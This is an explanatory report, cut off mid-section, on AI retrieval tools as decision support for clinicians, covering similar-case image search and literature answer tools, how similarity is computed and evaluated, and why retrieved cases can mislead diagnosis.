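# AI retrieval systems as decision support for clinicians: diagnostic benefit, automation bias and effects on patients

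## What retrieval-based decision support is and where it is used

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information while they are diagnosing a patient or deciding on care. Much of it gives a conclusion, such as the name of a disease or a risk score. Retrieval-based decision support instead searches stored material, such as past cases or documents, and takes two forms. Similar-case retrieval, which the technical literature calls content-based image retrieval (CBIR), uses an image, or part of one, to search an archive for past cases that look alike. A retrieval-augmented answer tool is a language model that searches a library of documents or records and then writes an answer based on what it found.

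### One scan, three kinds of output

A radiologist might be reading a chest CT, a stack of X-ray slices through the lungs, from a patient who is short of breath. The scan shows patches of haze and a fine mesh of lines. The radiologist has not seen this pattern before, and several lung diseases could produce it.

Without special software, radiologists have only slow options. *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), lists textbooks, websites, colleagues and manual searches of the hospital's picture archive. The archive may well hold a matching scan, but radiologists can search it only by keyword, and the written reports being searched are often incomplete or inconsistent. Many radiologists search the web instead. *Artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer-aided diagnosis, and radiomics* (Santos, Ferreira Júnior and colleagues,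 2019) gives "pulmonary hamartoma" (a benign lump in the lung) as a typical query, but a radiologist must already suspect a hamartoma to search for it.

Similar-case retrieval lets a radiologist use a scan as the search query. In software from the Vienna company contextflow, the user marks a region on one slice, and the program extends the mark into three dimensions before looking for similar patterns. Programs of this kind compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent images and are close together when the images are similar. The program returns a set of labelled old scans, and the radiologist still has to decide whether the similarity is meaningful. Spada and colleagues insist that the old cases need a reliable diagnosis, since even a very similar case can otherwise mislead. In this report, a verified diagnosis is one that tissue, laboratory tests, follow-up or an expert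 panel has confirmed.

To use an answer tool, a radiologist has to describe the scan in words. They might type a description of the patient and the scan into OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians from a US company of the same name. According to a product review titled *OpenEvidence*, the user gets a summary of the research and a linked list of references after some processing time, and can then ask a follow-up question. Whatever the description leaves out or misnames is lost to the search. If the radiologist mistakenly calls a mesh of lines on the scan "honeycombing" (clusters of small cysts in scarred lung), the tool will look for papers about honeycombing.

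The summary is written by a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions. Without retrieval, the model relies on patterns learned in training and can produce a fluent medical claim that has no supporting evidence. Retrieval supplies the model with source passages before it writes. Clinicians can check the summary against those passages, though the model may still misinterpret them.

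Santos and colleagues distinguish computer-aided diagnosis programs from image retrieval by their output. The programs generally give a single response, such as "benign" or "malignant", while image retrieval gives a set of cases similar to the unknown one.

Some tools blur the line between retrieving evidence and stating a diagnosis. contextflow also sells a malignancy score from a partner company, RevealDx, which compares a lung nodule with nodules whose outcomes are known and reports the similarity as a number from 0 to 1. Although the score is based on similarity, it gives the radiologist a conclusion, so it belongs with the tools that state a diagnosis. An answer tool may also name a disease in its text. The distinction is still useful because a clinician can inspect a retrieved scan or open a cited paper, whereas a bare "malignant" comes with neither. Much of the research on how clinicians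 respond to AI used tools that only state a conclusion, and the results may not apply to retrieval tools.

### From output to patient

These outputs affect patients only indirectly. The tool produces an output, the clinician forms a judgement with or without its help, the judgement leads to treatment or to no treatment, and that decision affects the patient's health. A tool can do well at any of these steps and still make no difference to the later ones.

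A correct output does not help the patient if the clinician ignores it or already knew the answer. A more accurate diagnosis does not change the treatment if the two possible diseases call for the same drug or if neither has a treatment. Even a better-chosen treatment can fail, or go to a patient who would have recovered anyway. Similarly, a wrong output does harm only if someone acts on it.

Some invented numbers show how quickly an effect can shrink. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 difficult scans and gets 800 right unaided. The software finds evidence pointing to the right disease in 150 of the 200 misses, and the radiologist accepts it in 75. The new diagnosis changes treatment for 25 patients, and 5 of them end up healthier. Among the 800 scans the radiologist would have read correctly, the software's output is misleading in 40. The radiologist follows it in 12, treatment changes in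 4, and one patient is worse off.

Tested alone, the software would succeed on 75% of the hard cases. The radiologist's accuracy would rise from 80% to 86.3% with the software. The net benefit would be to 4 patients in 1,000, which only a very large study could detect. All three results would be true, but it would be a serious mistake to cite the 75% figure as evidence of the benefit to patients.

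According to the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), about 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach sustained use, and model performance alone is rarely the reason.

### How researchers test the links

Researchers mostly use reader studies to test how a tool's output affects clinicians' judgement. Clinicians diagnose stored cases with and without the tool, and researchers score their answers against verified diagnoses. Because the patients' care is already over, these studies are safe. They are also fairly cheap, and researchers can include as many rare diseases or deliberately wrong outputs as they like. However, the setting is artificial, because the clinicians know that researchers are scoring them and no patient is waiting.

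Testing the later links calls for a randomized trial, in which researchers use chance to decide who gets the tool, so that the two groups differ, on average, only in access to it. If outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is the likely cause. Randomizing individual patients is awkward when the tool influences the clinician, who cannot unlearn what it showed them when treating patients assigned to go without it. Many trials are therefore cluster-randomized, which means they assign whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician.

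Trials also differ in the outcomes they measure. Process outcomes describe what clinicians did, such as the diagnoses they made, the drugs they prescribed or the quality of their notes. Patient outcomes describe what happened to patients, such as recovery, hospital admission or death. Even a large, well-run randomized trial may report only process outcomes.

Studies often report results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. If clinicians get 60 of 100 cases right without a tool, their odds of being right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If they get 70 of 100 right with it, the odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. Dividing 2.33 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of about 1.56, where 1 would mean no difference. Correct diagnoses rose from 60 to 70, which is about 17%, so an odds ratio of 1.56 does not mean 56% more correct diagnoses.

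A confidence interval gives a sense of how far chance could have shifted such a figure. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. In the example, with 100 independent cases in each group, the interval around 1.56 runs from about 0.87 to 2.79. This range includes 1, so the tool may have made no difference. With 1,000 cases in each group and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to between 1.29 and 1.87, and it would be hard to argue that the tool made no difference.

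### Answer tools: fast and very wide adoption

The largest study of use, published in JAMA on October 15, 2026, is by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues. It examined how about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners had used OpenEvidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that these clinicians sent 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026, and that the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, a French-language summary of the study, adds that 90% of users return from one month to the next, which suggests that they are not merely curious about a new tool.

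Only 13.9% of the clinicians' 270 million queries concerned diagnosis, though that is still more than 37 million questions. Clinical decision making as a whole accounted for 51.9%, and Jeannot puts treatment at 33.1%. A language model sorted the queries into these categories, so the shares depend on how accurately it sorted them. Jeannot points out that most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis or exam questions, while clinicians ask more often about treatment.

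Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, reports that the heaviest users were physicians within ten years of graduation, who used the platform about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. Bihorac also notes that questions about fields other than the clinician's own made up at least 35% of the total in every specialty, with a high of 88% in emergency medicine. The emergency medicine figure may partly reflect how the researchers drew the boundaries, since an emergency physician's ordinary work overlaps with nearly every other specialty. Even 35% is a large share, and clinicians asking outside their own field are poorly placed to spot a wrong answer. Jeannot sees in this a greater risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

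The study measured use but did not assess whether the answers were right or whether patients did better, as Jena acknowledges. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which relays NBC News reporting, notes that the core product is free to licensed clinicians because drug and medical-device companies pay to advertise on it.

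Some tools other than OpenEvidence search the patient's records as well as the literature. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a retrieval-augmented assistant inside the record system of a European university hospital. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to everyone, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it in five months, or about 15 each, mostly to find information or get help with documentation. The publisher Elsevier is trying something similar with its product ClinicalKey AI, which 56 clinicians at four sites are testing with patient charts, according to Health Data Management's *Elsevier reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches charts* (2026). The early evaluations asked clinicians how useful they found it, and high ratings are weak evidence that it improves their judgement,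 let alone their patients' health.

### Similar-case retrieval: on sale, but hard to find

Spada and colleagues cite a figure of 48% of European radiologists actively using AI to detect, classify and report findings. But they report that no commercial system for content-based image retrieval currently exists for clinical radiology, and that the few prototypes remain in academic settings. They find the technique further along in pathology, where the search tools SMILY and Yottixel have shown that it can work on tissue images, though no tool there has reached widespread diagnostic use either.

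The claim about radiology is too strong. The company contextflow put its product SEARCH Lung CT on the market years ago. The entry *contextflow SERACH Lung CT* [sic] in beudamed, an unofficial copy of the European Union's device register, describes it as a content-based image retrieval application. The entry lists it in class IIa, the lower of the EU's two middle risk classes for medical devices, and as on the market in Austria, Germany and the Netherlands. By July 2022 contextflow was reporting that Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands used the software in its radiology workflow. The review's own table of example studies includes a test of this system on 108 chest CTs, in which reading time fell by 31.3%, a result the company also advertises.

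It is unclear whether the product now on sale still includes SEARCH. When contextflow added nodule detection, nodule tracking and measurements of lung tissue, it renamed the product ADVANCE Chest CT and told customers that SEARCH remained available inside it. In late November 2026 the company's product page, contextflow's *ADVANCE Chest CT*, still listed SEARCH among the features, with "retrieval of similar cases to yours from a curated knowledge base". But the sales flyer that contextflow issued in July 2026 covers nodules, tissue analysis, coronary calcium, malignancy scoring and blood clots in the lung, and does not mention similar cases. The device-register copy, beudamed's *contextflow ADVANCE Chest CT*, includes SEARCH in its description of version 2.0 but describes no features for version 3.1.

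Similar-case retrieval for lung CT appears to be on sale in Europe, as a secondary feature of a package that contextflow now markets mainly for detection and measurement. The Australian company 4DMedical bought contextflow in August 2026, and its announcement focuses on lung cancer screening and workflow rather than search. contextflow says hospitals and researchers in 15 European countries use its technology, but that figure covers the whole suite, and the number of radiologists who run image searches could be far smaller.

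In their review, Spada and colleagues want retrieved cases to have a diagnosis confirmed by tissue or another accepted clinical standard, ideally with follow-up. *contextflow ADVANCE Chest CT*, a listing in the software marketplace of the imaging company Sectra, describes the SEARCH archive as "expert-labeled retrospective cases". An expert's label on a pattern in the lung is useful, but it is weaker evidence than a biopsy result. Spada and colleagues didn't limit their claim to systems that meet their standard, but if they meant that nobody sells one, they may be right.

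Logistics probably explain much of the gap in adoption. A US clinician needs only a professional identification number and an internet connection to start using OpenEvidence, and Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) reports that doctors often bypass their hospital's IT department to use AI this way. contextflow's software runs inside the hospital's own network and connects to its image viewer, so a radiologist cannot sign up individually. Similar-case retrieval also needs an archive that someone has to build, whereas answer tools can search the new articles that journals publish every week. Spada and colleagues name the lack of curated image databases with verified diagnoses as one of the main barriers to similar-case retrieval, along with unclear regulation and the absence of a standard way to measure the quality of retrieved cases.

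## How a system decides that two cases are similar

To find cases similar to the chest CT with its haze and mesh, a search program measures how close the scan's embedding is to those of the stored cases. Which cases count as close depends on how the developers trained the network, and this differs from one system to the next.

### From a marked region to a list of cases

In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation of chest CTs* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022), a Vienna group used a research prototype of contextflow's SEARCH Lung CT to search an archive of 6,542 chest CTs. Experts had labelled these scans for 19 patterns, such as honeycombing, emphysema, nodules and ground-glass opacity (haze). The labels describe appearances, most of which can come from several diseases.

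The developers first used software to outline the lungs in each archived scan and cut them into small patches, more than five billion in total. A convolutional neural network, which detects edges and textures and combines them into larger shapes, then converted each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that work like coordinates. Two numbers would place a patch on a flat map, but embeddings often have a hundred or more, and few of them correspond to anything a radiologist could name.

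To search, the radiologist draws a rectangle on one slice. The same network embeds the rectangle, and the program estimates which three of the 19 patterns the rectangle most likely shows. The program then looks up the nearest stored patches for each of those three patterns.

Calculating billions of distances would take too long, so the developers built an index for each pattern. The index has two levels, one for a patch's rough location in the embedding space and one for its exact location. The program searches only the promising areas, which takes less than a second. The usual drawback of such a shortcut is that the program can miss a close match just across the border of an area it skipped. Smaller archives don't need the shortcut. *CheXtriev* (2026), a search system for chest X-rays, compares the query with every stored image.

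The radiologist then sees similar cases sorted under the three patterns and can open any case for details. The screen also lists diseases that can cause the main pattern, with links to the online reference Radiopaedia. This list depends only on the main pattern, so it doesn't change with the patients the search finds.

Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe a Berlin system for MRI scans of the orbit (the eye socket) in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*. The radiologist doesn't need to mark anything. They open a slice where the lesion is clearly visible and click a button, and the program shows a range of diagnoses in order of image similarity. The archive covers 77 conditions, all with verified diagnoses.

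### Ranking four cases by hand

Most systems measure closeness in one of two ways. For a query q and a stored case c, each a list of n numbers, the Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

d(q, c) = √[(q₁ − c₁)² + (q₂ − c₂)² + … + (qₙ − cₙ)²]

Cosine similarity instead compares the directions in which the two lists point from zero:

cos(q, c) = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ) / (|q| × |c|), where |q| = √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²)

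A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and lower values mean less similar cases. With distance, smaller is better.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the first happens to reflect the amount of haze and the second the amount of mesh. The radiologist's scan is (3, 4), and the archive holds four invented cases.

| Case | Embedding | Euclidean distance | Rank | Cosine similarity | Rank |
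|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 5) | 1.00 | 1 | 0.995 | 2 |
| B | (6, 8) | 5.00 | 4 | 1.000 | 1 |
| C | (4, 3) | 1.41 | 2 | 0.960 | 3 |
| D | (0, 5) | 3.16 | 3 | 0.800 | 4 |

For case B, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the cosine is (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1. B has the same mix of haze and mesh as the query, but twice as much of both, so it ranks last by Euclidean distance and first by cosine similarity. B may be the best case in the archive for a radiologist who wants to know which disease produces this mix, but it is a poor guide to how patients with disease as extensive as the query's fare.

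Developers can remove the disagreement between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity by scaling every embedding to length 1. The squared distance then equals 2 − 2cos(q, c), so both measures rank cases in the same order. In this example, scaling would also discard information about how much disease there is.

### How training sets the distances

An untrained network would place the patches more or less arbitrarily. Training moves them, and the examples developers choose determine which images end up close together.

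*Similar image search for histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) describes the network behind SMILY, Google's pathology search tool. Each training example contained a reference image, a second image of the same class and a third of a different class. Training adjusted the network so that the reference lay closer to the second image than to the third. The roughly 500 million training images showed things like dogs, trees and manufactured objects, and none showed tissue under a microscope. The network still worked on tissue to a degree. In 62.0% of searches with prostate samples, at least one of the first five results showed the same feature as the query, such as an artery or a nerve, compared with 28.3% for random picks.

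The Vienna developers trained their system on expert labels so that patches with the same pattern got similar embeddings. The Berlin developers started from DINOv2, a network that had learned general visual features from unlabelled images, and trained it further on public radiology datasets. The network processes each slice in small squares. The developers pooled the squares' features and joined them to a summary of the whole slice to get one embedding per slice.

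They then fine-tuned the network with a loss called ArcFace. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is, and training reduces it. ArcFace assigns each class a direction in the embedding space and measures the angle θ between an image and the direction of its own class. It then adds a fixed margin m, using cos(θ + m) in place of cos θ. Suppose the margin is 20 degrees, and an image lies 30 degrees from its own class and 45 degrees from the nearest wrong one. The image is already closer to its own class, but the margin makes its 30 degrees count as 50, so training keeps moving it closer. This produces tight clusters with gaps between them, which helps a search find images of the same class.

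The Berlin classes were presumably the verified diagnoses. If so, the two systems define similarity differently. In the Vienna system, two patches of honeycombing should be neighbours whatever disease caused them, whereas the Berlin system should match patients with the same kind of tumour even if their scans look rather different.

Many newer systems train on pairs of items that belong together, such as a scan and its report. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MedHEB*, a set of tests for medical embeddings, give the standard formula for the loss on one query:

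loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, t⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(q, tⱼ)/τ) ]

Here t⁺ is the query's true partner, and the sum runs over the partner and all the other items in the same training batch. The temperature τ controls how much small differences count. Suppose the partner has a cosine of 0.8 with the query, two other items have 0.6 and 0.5, and τ is 0.1. The fraction is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶ + e⁵), or about 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If the partner's cosine were 0.6, the loss would be 0.86, and training would change the model more to bring the pair together and move the others away.

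The formula treats every other item in the batch as a mismatch, which is often false in medicine. Two normal chest X-rays from different patients look alike to a radiologist, yet training would push them apart. In their model, Li and colleagues leave out any item that scores more than 0.1 above the true partner, assuming it is probably also a match. Such details can greatly change results. In *NeuroCBIR* (2026), a search system for brain MRI, an extra term that kept anatomically similar brains close together raised the mean average precision over the top five results from 79.0% to 97.0%. This score rewards correct results near the top.

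### Same look, same disease, same treatment

An ideal match would look like the patient's scan and come from someone who had the same disease and needed the same treatment, but an actual match may meet only some of these criteria.

*A Vision–language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a CT of a kidney with hydronephrosis, which is swelling caused by backed-up urine. Given this scan, an ordinary search system returned one of renal sinus cysts, which are sacs of fluid in the centre of the kidney. Both conditions appear as pockets of fluid in about the same place. But a blocked kidney may need draining quickly to save it, while doctors can usually leave these cysts alone, so a radiologist who trusted the match could miss an emergency.

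A retrieved case may share a patient's diagnosis and still be a misleading guide to treatment. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), for example, has several forms. According to Choe, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, one class of drugs, the phosphodiesterase-4 inhibitors, suits only COPD patients with chronic bronchitis, while those who also have features of asthma respond better to inhaled steroids.

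Two different diagnostic labels can lead to the same care. In the study by Rumberger and colleagues, a specialist judging the radiologists' answers accepted any diagnosis accurate enough to lead to the right treatment, partly because hospitals classify orbital lesions differently. This standard is sensible for patients, but it is looser than requiring the exact disease.

### The semantic gap

Researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the mismatch between what a computer extracts from an image and what the image means to an expert. Spada and colleagues give the example of a "spiculated mass", a lump with spikes radiating from it. A radiologist sees a possible cancer, while the computer starts with brightness, edges and textures.

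Older systems used hand-designed features and often failed to bridge the gap. Deep learning narrowed it, but a network trained only on images cannot distinguish the visible differences that matter to a doctor from those that don't. Radiologists and pathologists describe many of the important differences in their reports. If a network trains on images paired with reports, using a loss like the one above, a scan of a spiculated mass moves towards text containing those words, and therefore towards other scans whose reports mention such a mass.

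*Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes PathSearch, a system trained on 6,926 tissue slides and their reports. A single embedding for an entire slide can blur small but important details, so PathSearch uses several embeddings per slide to compare images. It also keeps a summary embedding trained to match the slide's report. On 502 held-out slides, the first result had the right cancer type for 91.4% of image queries and 88.8% of text queries. On prostate slides from another hospital, the figure for image queries fell to 83.9%, even though the task was only to tell benign from malignant.

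Zhang and colleagues broke reports down into 42 anatomical structures, 69 findings and 28 diseases. Their system, MedReCo, takes an image and the name of one of these, and ranks other images by similarity in that respect alone. They tested it on six groups of conditions that radiologists easily confuse. Its first result was correct more often than the best competing system's, by an average of 8.6 percentage points, and by 17.2 points when distinguishing hydronephrosis from renal sinus cysts. The competing systems could not use the name of the finding, so some of the gain probably comes from the extra information in the query.

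A system trained on text can still misjudge which cases are similar. Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *QureRadEmbed*, point out that a broad biomedical measure of similarity can miss which side or lobe a finding is in, how large or severe it is, and how certain the radiologist was. They trained a model on these details and tested whether it could match a report's findings to that report's conclusion. On one public collection of chest X-ray reports, the right conclusion ranked first in only 10.5% of searches, up from 6.6% before the extra training.

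Models that are good at one kind of matching also tend to be worse at others. Li and colleagues tested models on 107 retrieval tasks and found that those good at matching images to text were less reliable at matching across scan types, such as CT to MRI, or when the target was a small region. SigLIP, a general-purpose model, ranked the right item first in 31.4% of searches for an image of the same class, 6.8% of searches across scan types and 2.7% of searches for a region that matched a description.

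### Measuring the quality of a search

To score a search, researchers decide which stored cases count as relevant. Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. In one PathSearch example, the query was a slide of ductal breast cancer, and the first five results were four ductal cancers and one lobular cancer, so precision at 5 was 80%.

Recall at k is the share of the relevant cases in the archive that appear in the first k results. If the archive held 40 ductal cancers and 4 of the first 5 results were ductal cancers, recall at 5 would be 4 out of 40, or 10%. A looser measure, hit at k, counts a search as successful if at least one of the first k results is relevant. It may suit a radiologist who needs only one good precedent, but it doesn't show how many irrelevant cases they must look through to find it.

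Choe and colleagues tested a search system for obstructive lung disease on an archive of 600 chest CTs. The system represented each scan as an embedding made up of measurements, such as the amount of emphysema and the thickness of the airway walls, and compared embeddings by cosine distance. The 50 queries were follow-up scans taken about three years after a first scan, from patients whose lungs had not visibly changed. The correct answer was the patient's own earlier scan. It came first in 40% of searches, in the top three in 60% and in the top five in 68% (a table in the same paper gives 66%). Five random picks would include it less than 1% of the time.

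Recognising the same lungs is a narrow test because clinicians want to find other patients. Two chest radiologists therefore rated the five results of each search for visual similarity. They gave 64.8% of the results a 4 or 5 out of 5, giving a precision at 5 of about 65% if those scores count as relevant. The share fell from 81% for the first result to 50% for the fifth, so the system's ranking reflected the radiologists' judgements. But one radiologist gave high scores to 53.2% of the results and the other to 76.4%. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because specialists disagree this much about what looks similar, a difference of a few points between two systems probably means little.

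*A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (Shmueli, Bressem and Hope, 2026) describes the largest of these tests, which covers many diseases and contains 86,144 pairs of images from 56,013 published case reports. Doctors who describe an unusual patient often cite earlier reports of similar ones, so the researchers used language models to read reports linked by citation and match images by their captions. Two images counted as clinically similar if they shared a type of scan, a body region and a type of abnormality. Two reviewers checked 163 of the pairs and judged that 90.2% matched overall, although 13 of the pairs they accepted were borderline on the type of scan or the body region.

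When Shmueli and colleagues trained an existing model, BiomedCLIP, on these pairs, the share of searches with a listed partner in the top ten rose from 21.5% to 28.3%. Adding a short text that named the finding raised the share to 43.0% for the trained model and 29.7% for the untrained one. In an example the researchers chose as an illustration, the partner of a splenic artery aneurysm (a bulge in the artery that supplies the spleen) moved from 29th place to first among 7,844 candidates.

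These numbers understate performance in some ways, because the dataset lists only some of the truly similar images and a good result can count as a failure. A radiologist who looked at the top five results for 17 of the image-and-text searches found at least one with the right diagnosis in 12 of them. But the numbers also overstate performance, because the search text came from the description of the correct pair. Similar-case retrieval would be most useful to a radiologist who has never seen an aneurysm of this artery, and that radiologist cannot type its name.

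### Letting the clinician choose

In all of these systems except MedReCo, developers decide in advance what counts as similar. This can be awkward because the right definition depends on why the clinician is searching. A pathologist looking for an artery, for example, may or may not need it to come from the same organ. When SMILY's archive included breast, colon and prostate tissue, 65.3% of searches found the right tissue feature in the top five results, but only 40.0% found the right feature in the right organ.

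Google researchers gave SMILY three controls that did not require retraining the network (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019, *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*). Pathologists could crop the image and search with the crop. They could select good results, and the program then searched with the average of those embeddings. They could also move a slider to ask for more or less of a named feature, such as fused glands, which help to distinguish one grade of prostate cancer from the next.

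To build a slider, pathologists labelled which of 100 images showed the feature. A simple classifier then found the boundary in the embedding space between images with and without the feature. The direction V is at right angles to this boundary and points towards more of the feature. Moving the slider by 0.5 changes the query from q to q + 0.5V, and the program searches again. In the hand-ranked example, suppose V is (2, −2), meaning more haze and less mesh. The same move changes the query from (3, 4) to (4, 3), and case C moves to first place with a distance of zero.

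Cai and colleagues compared the full tool, including its controls, with a plain list of results in a study of 12 pathologists, who each assessed six difficult prostate images. On seven-point scales, the pathologists rated the cases they found with the controls as more useful (4.7 against 3.7) and the system as more capable (6.0 against 4.7). The controls had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy, though a study with only 72 readings could easily miss a modest effect in either direction. The pathologists trusted the system more with the controls, but it is not clear that this is an improvement if their diagnoses were no better.

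Cai and colleagues warn that the controls also create a risk of confirmation bias, and one participant raised the same worry about the sliders. Some pathologists felt reassured when each adjustment returned more cases with the diagnosis they already had in mind. If they had steered the search towards that diagnosis, the extra cases were partly a result of their own adjustments. The slider for fused glands, when set to its maximum, also sometimes wrongly returned harmless connective tissue with small dots that looked similar.

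In 2019, the research system SMILY let users choose the kind of similarity when searching pathology images. MedReCo, also a research system, did the same for radiology in June 2026. Spada and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no existing system offered clinicians this choice, although SMILY already had. A simpler aid is to show clinicians what drove a match. CheXtriev hides one anatomical region of the retrieved X-ray at a time and recalculates the similarity. If the score drops sharply when the heart is hidden, the match depended mostly on the heart, and a radiologist interested in the lungs can skip that image.

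### Matching whole disease courses

A single scan also does not show how a patient's condition is changing. Spada and colleagues propose "trajectory retrieval", which would search for patients whose scans and clinical data changed in similar ways over time. It would show what happened to those earlier patients rather than give a forecast.

Suppose a patient's lung nodule measured 6, 8 and 11 mm on three yearly scans. The archive holds one patient whose nodule stayed at 11 mm throughout and another whose nodule grew from 5 to 7 to 10 mm. A search on the latest scan alone ranks the first patient higher, because the sizes differ by 0 mm rather than 1 mm. Over the whole series, the Euclidean distances are 5.8 and 1.7 mm, so the second patient is the better match. The growth matters because a growing nodule is more likely to be cancer than a stable one.

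This remains a proposal. The closest existing work that Spada and colleagues identify, a test called TemMed-Bench, covers only two time points per patient. Patients do not return at regular yearly intervals, and few datasets record how a disease progressed or responded to treatment, so developers have little to train on. Because of privacy rules, hospitals often strip the dates from scans before sharing them, and without dates a program cannot tell whether a nodule grew by 5 mm in two months or in two years. Keeping the intervals between scans while removing the calendar dates would solve that problem, but a long series of scans makes it easier to identify the patient.

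## How much a similar past case says about the present patient

The radiologist searches for scans similar to the hazy, meshed chest CT and gets ten old ones back. Eight come from patients with disease A and two from patients with disease B, so the radiologist might conclude that this patient has about an 80% chance of having A. Some developers build this counting into the software. *MedImageInsight* (2024) describes an embedding model that classifies a new image by a vote among the 20 nearest stored images, giving closer images more weight.

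The step from the ten scans to the patient depends on four premises:

1. The retrieved cases look like this one.
2. Their recorded diagnoses are correct.
3. The archive contains the disease this patient has.
4. Each disease is as common in the archive as in the clinic.

If all four conditions hold, the patient probably has the most common diagnosis among the results. But any of them can fail, and if only the fourth fails, the 80% can drop to 17%.

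### Do the cases really look alike?

Embeddings can pick up differences between images that have nothing to do with disease. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, tested three large networks that turn tissue images into embeddings. A classifier given only the lung tissue embeddings from one network, UNI, identified the right hospital out of 12 for 72% of images. Hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue in their own ways, and this leaves traces in the embeddings. Standardizing the colours helped only partly. For breast tissue, it lowered the classifier's accuracy from 67.5% to 50%, still far above chance with 13 hospitals.

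These traces also affect searches. UNI's first result had the right label in 74% of searches when the queries and the archive came from the same hospitals, but in only 57% when they came from different hospitals. Taking a majority vote among the first five results raised these figures only slightly, to 77% and 61%. Some of the accuracy in the same-hospital test probably came from matching cases by hospital.

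Even a close visual match may not settle the diagnosis, because different diseases can look the same. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of network to classify magnified photographs of skin lesions and found 823 images that all five got wrong. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then assessed 190 of these difficult images and 80 that all five networks got right. After the researchers excluded difficult images of poor quality, the dermatologists' diagnoses were correct for 29.6% of the remaining difficult images and 66.2% of the images the networks got right. Among the difficult images, the majority diagnosis was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, for 13 of 26 harmless moles, and mole for 18 of 58 melanomas. If a melanoma looks enough like a mole to mislead both experts and networks, a search for similar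 cases will probably return moles too.

Some diseases are also much easier to match than others. *Self-Supervised Text-Vision Alignment for Automated Brain MRI Abnormality Detection* reports that 93% of the first 15 results were correct in brain MRI searches for cavities left by surgery, but only 72% in searches for Alzheimer's disease. The wrong results often showed conditions that looked similar or were ambiguous.

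### Are the labels right?

Baldi, Murace and colleagues (2009), in *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system*, built a search system on an archive of 20,491 pigmented skin lesions. Doctors removed the suspicious lesions, and two pathologists examined each one. For ethical reasons, the doctors rightly did not remove clearly benign lesions, so those labels rest on the doctors' impressions. Any melanoma that a doctor mistook for a benign lesion was therefore archived as benign. A later search with an image of a similar melanoma could return that case and falsely reassure the clinician.

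*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) points out that a label taken from a written report may reflect only what the radiologist saw, or may also draw on blood tests and other results. If it reflects only the image, counting the labels is partly circular. Eight matches labelled A show that earlier radiologists called this appearance A, and they may all have made the same mistake. Hospitals can also use different grading scales, so the same image may get different labels at different hospitals. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for this except to align the labels or redo some by hand.

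### When the archive lacks the disease

A search for the most similar cases always returns some, even if none of them closely resembles the patient's. If the patient has disease C and the archive contains only cases of A and B, the radiologist still gets ten scans labelled A or B. Unless the program shows how similar each case is or gives a warning, it presents these scans in the same way as close matches.

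An archive is likely to lack the patient's condition often, because rare diseases are common when taken together. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used a collection of skin cases in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* in which 26 common conditions made up about 80% of the cases. Another 199 conditions made up the rest, some with only a single case. An archive of just the 26 common conditions would have no correct match for about one patient in five.

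An archive has no past cases of a disease that has only just appeared. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of COVID-19 pneumonia, which at first could only have matched older kinds of pneumonia. Old cases can also become poor guides to a known disease. According to the same paper, a model trained on COVID-19 patients from before vaccination would greatly overestimate the risk of death afterwards. A radiologist who looked up what happened to similar patients from 2020 could make the same error.

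One partial remedy is a "reject option", which *Evaluation of Various Open-Set Medical Imaging Tasks with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes for programs that name a disease. A search program could similarly warn the user when even the nearest past case differs from the patient's by more than a set limit. This should catch a knee X-ray sent to a chest archive, but it is less likely to catch a rare lung disease that closely resembles a common one, which is when the radiologist most needs the warning.

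### Correcting for how common each disease is

Suppose the first three premises hold, and the archive contains 1,000 patients with A and 1,000 with B. In the radiologist's clinic, only 5% of patients who come for this kind of scan have A, and 95% have B.

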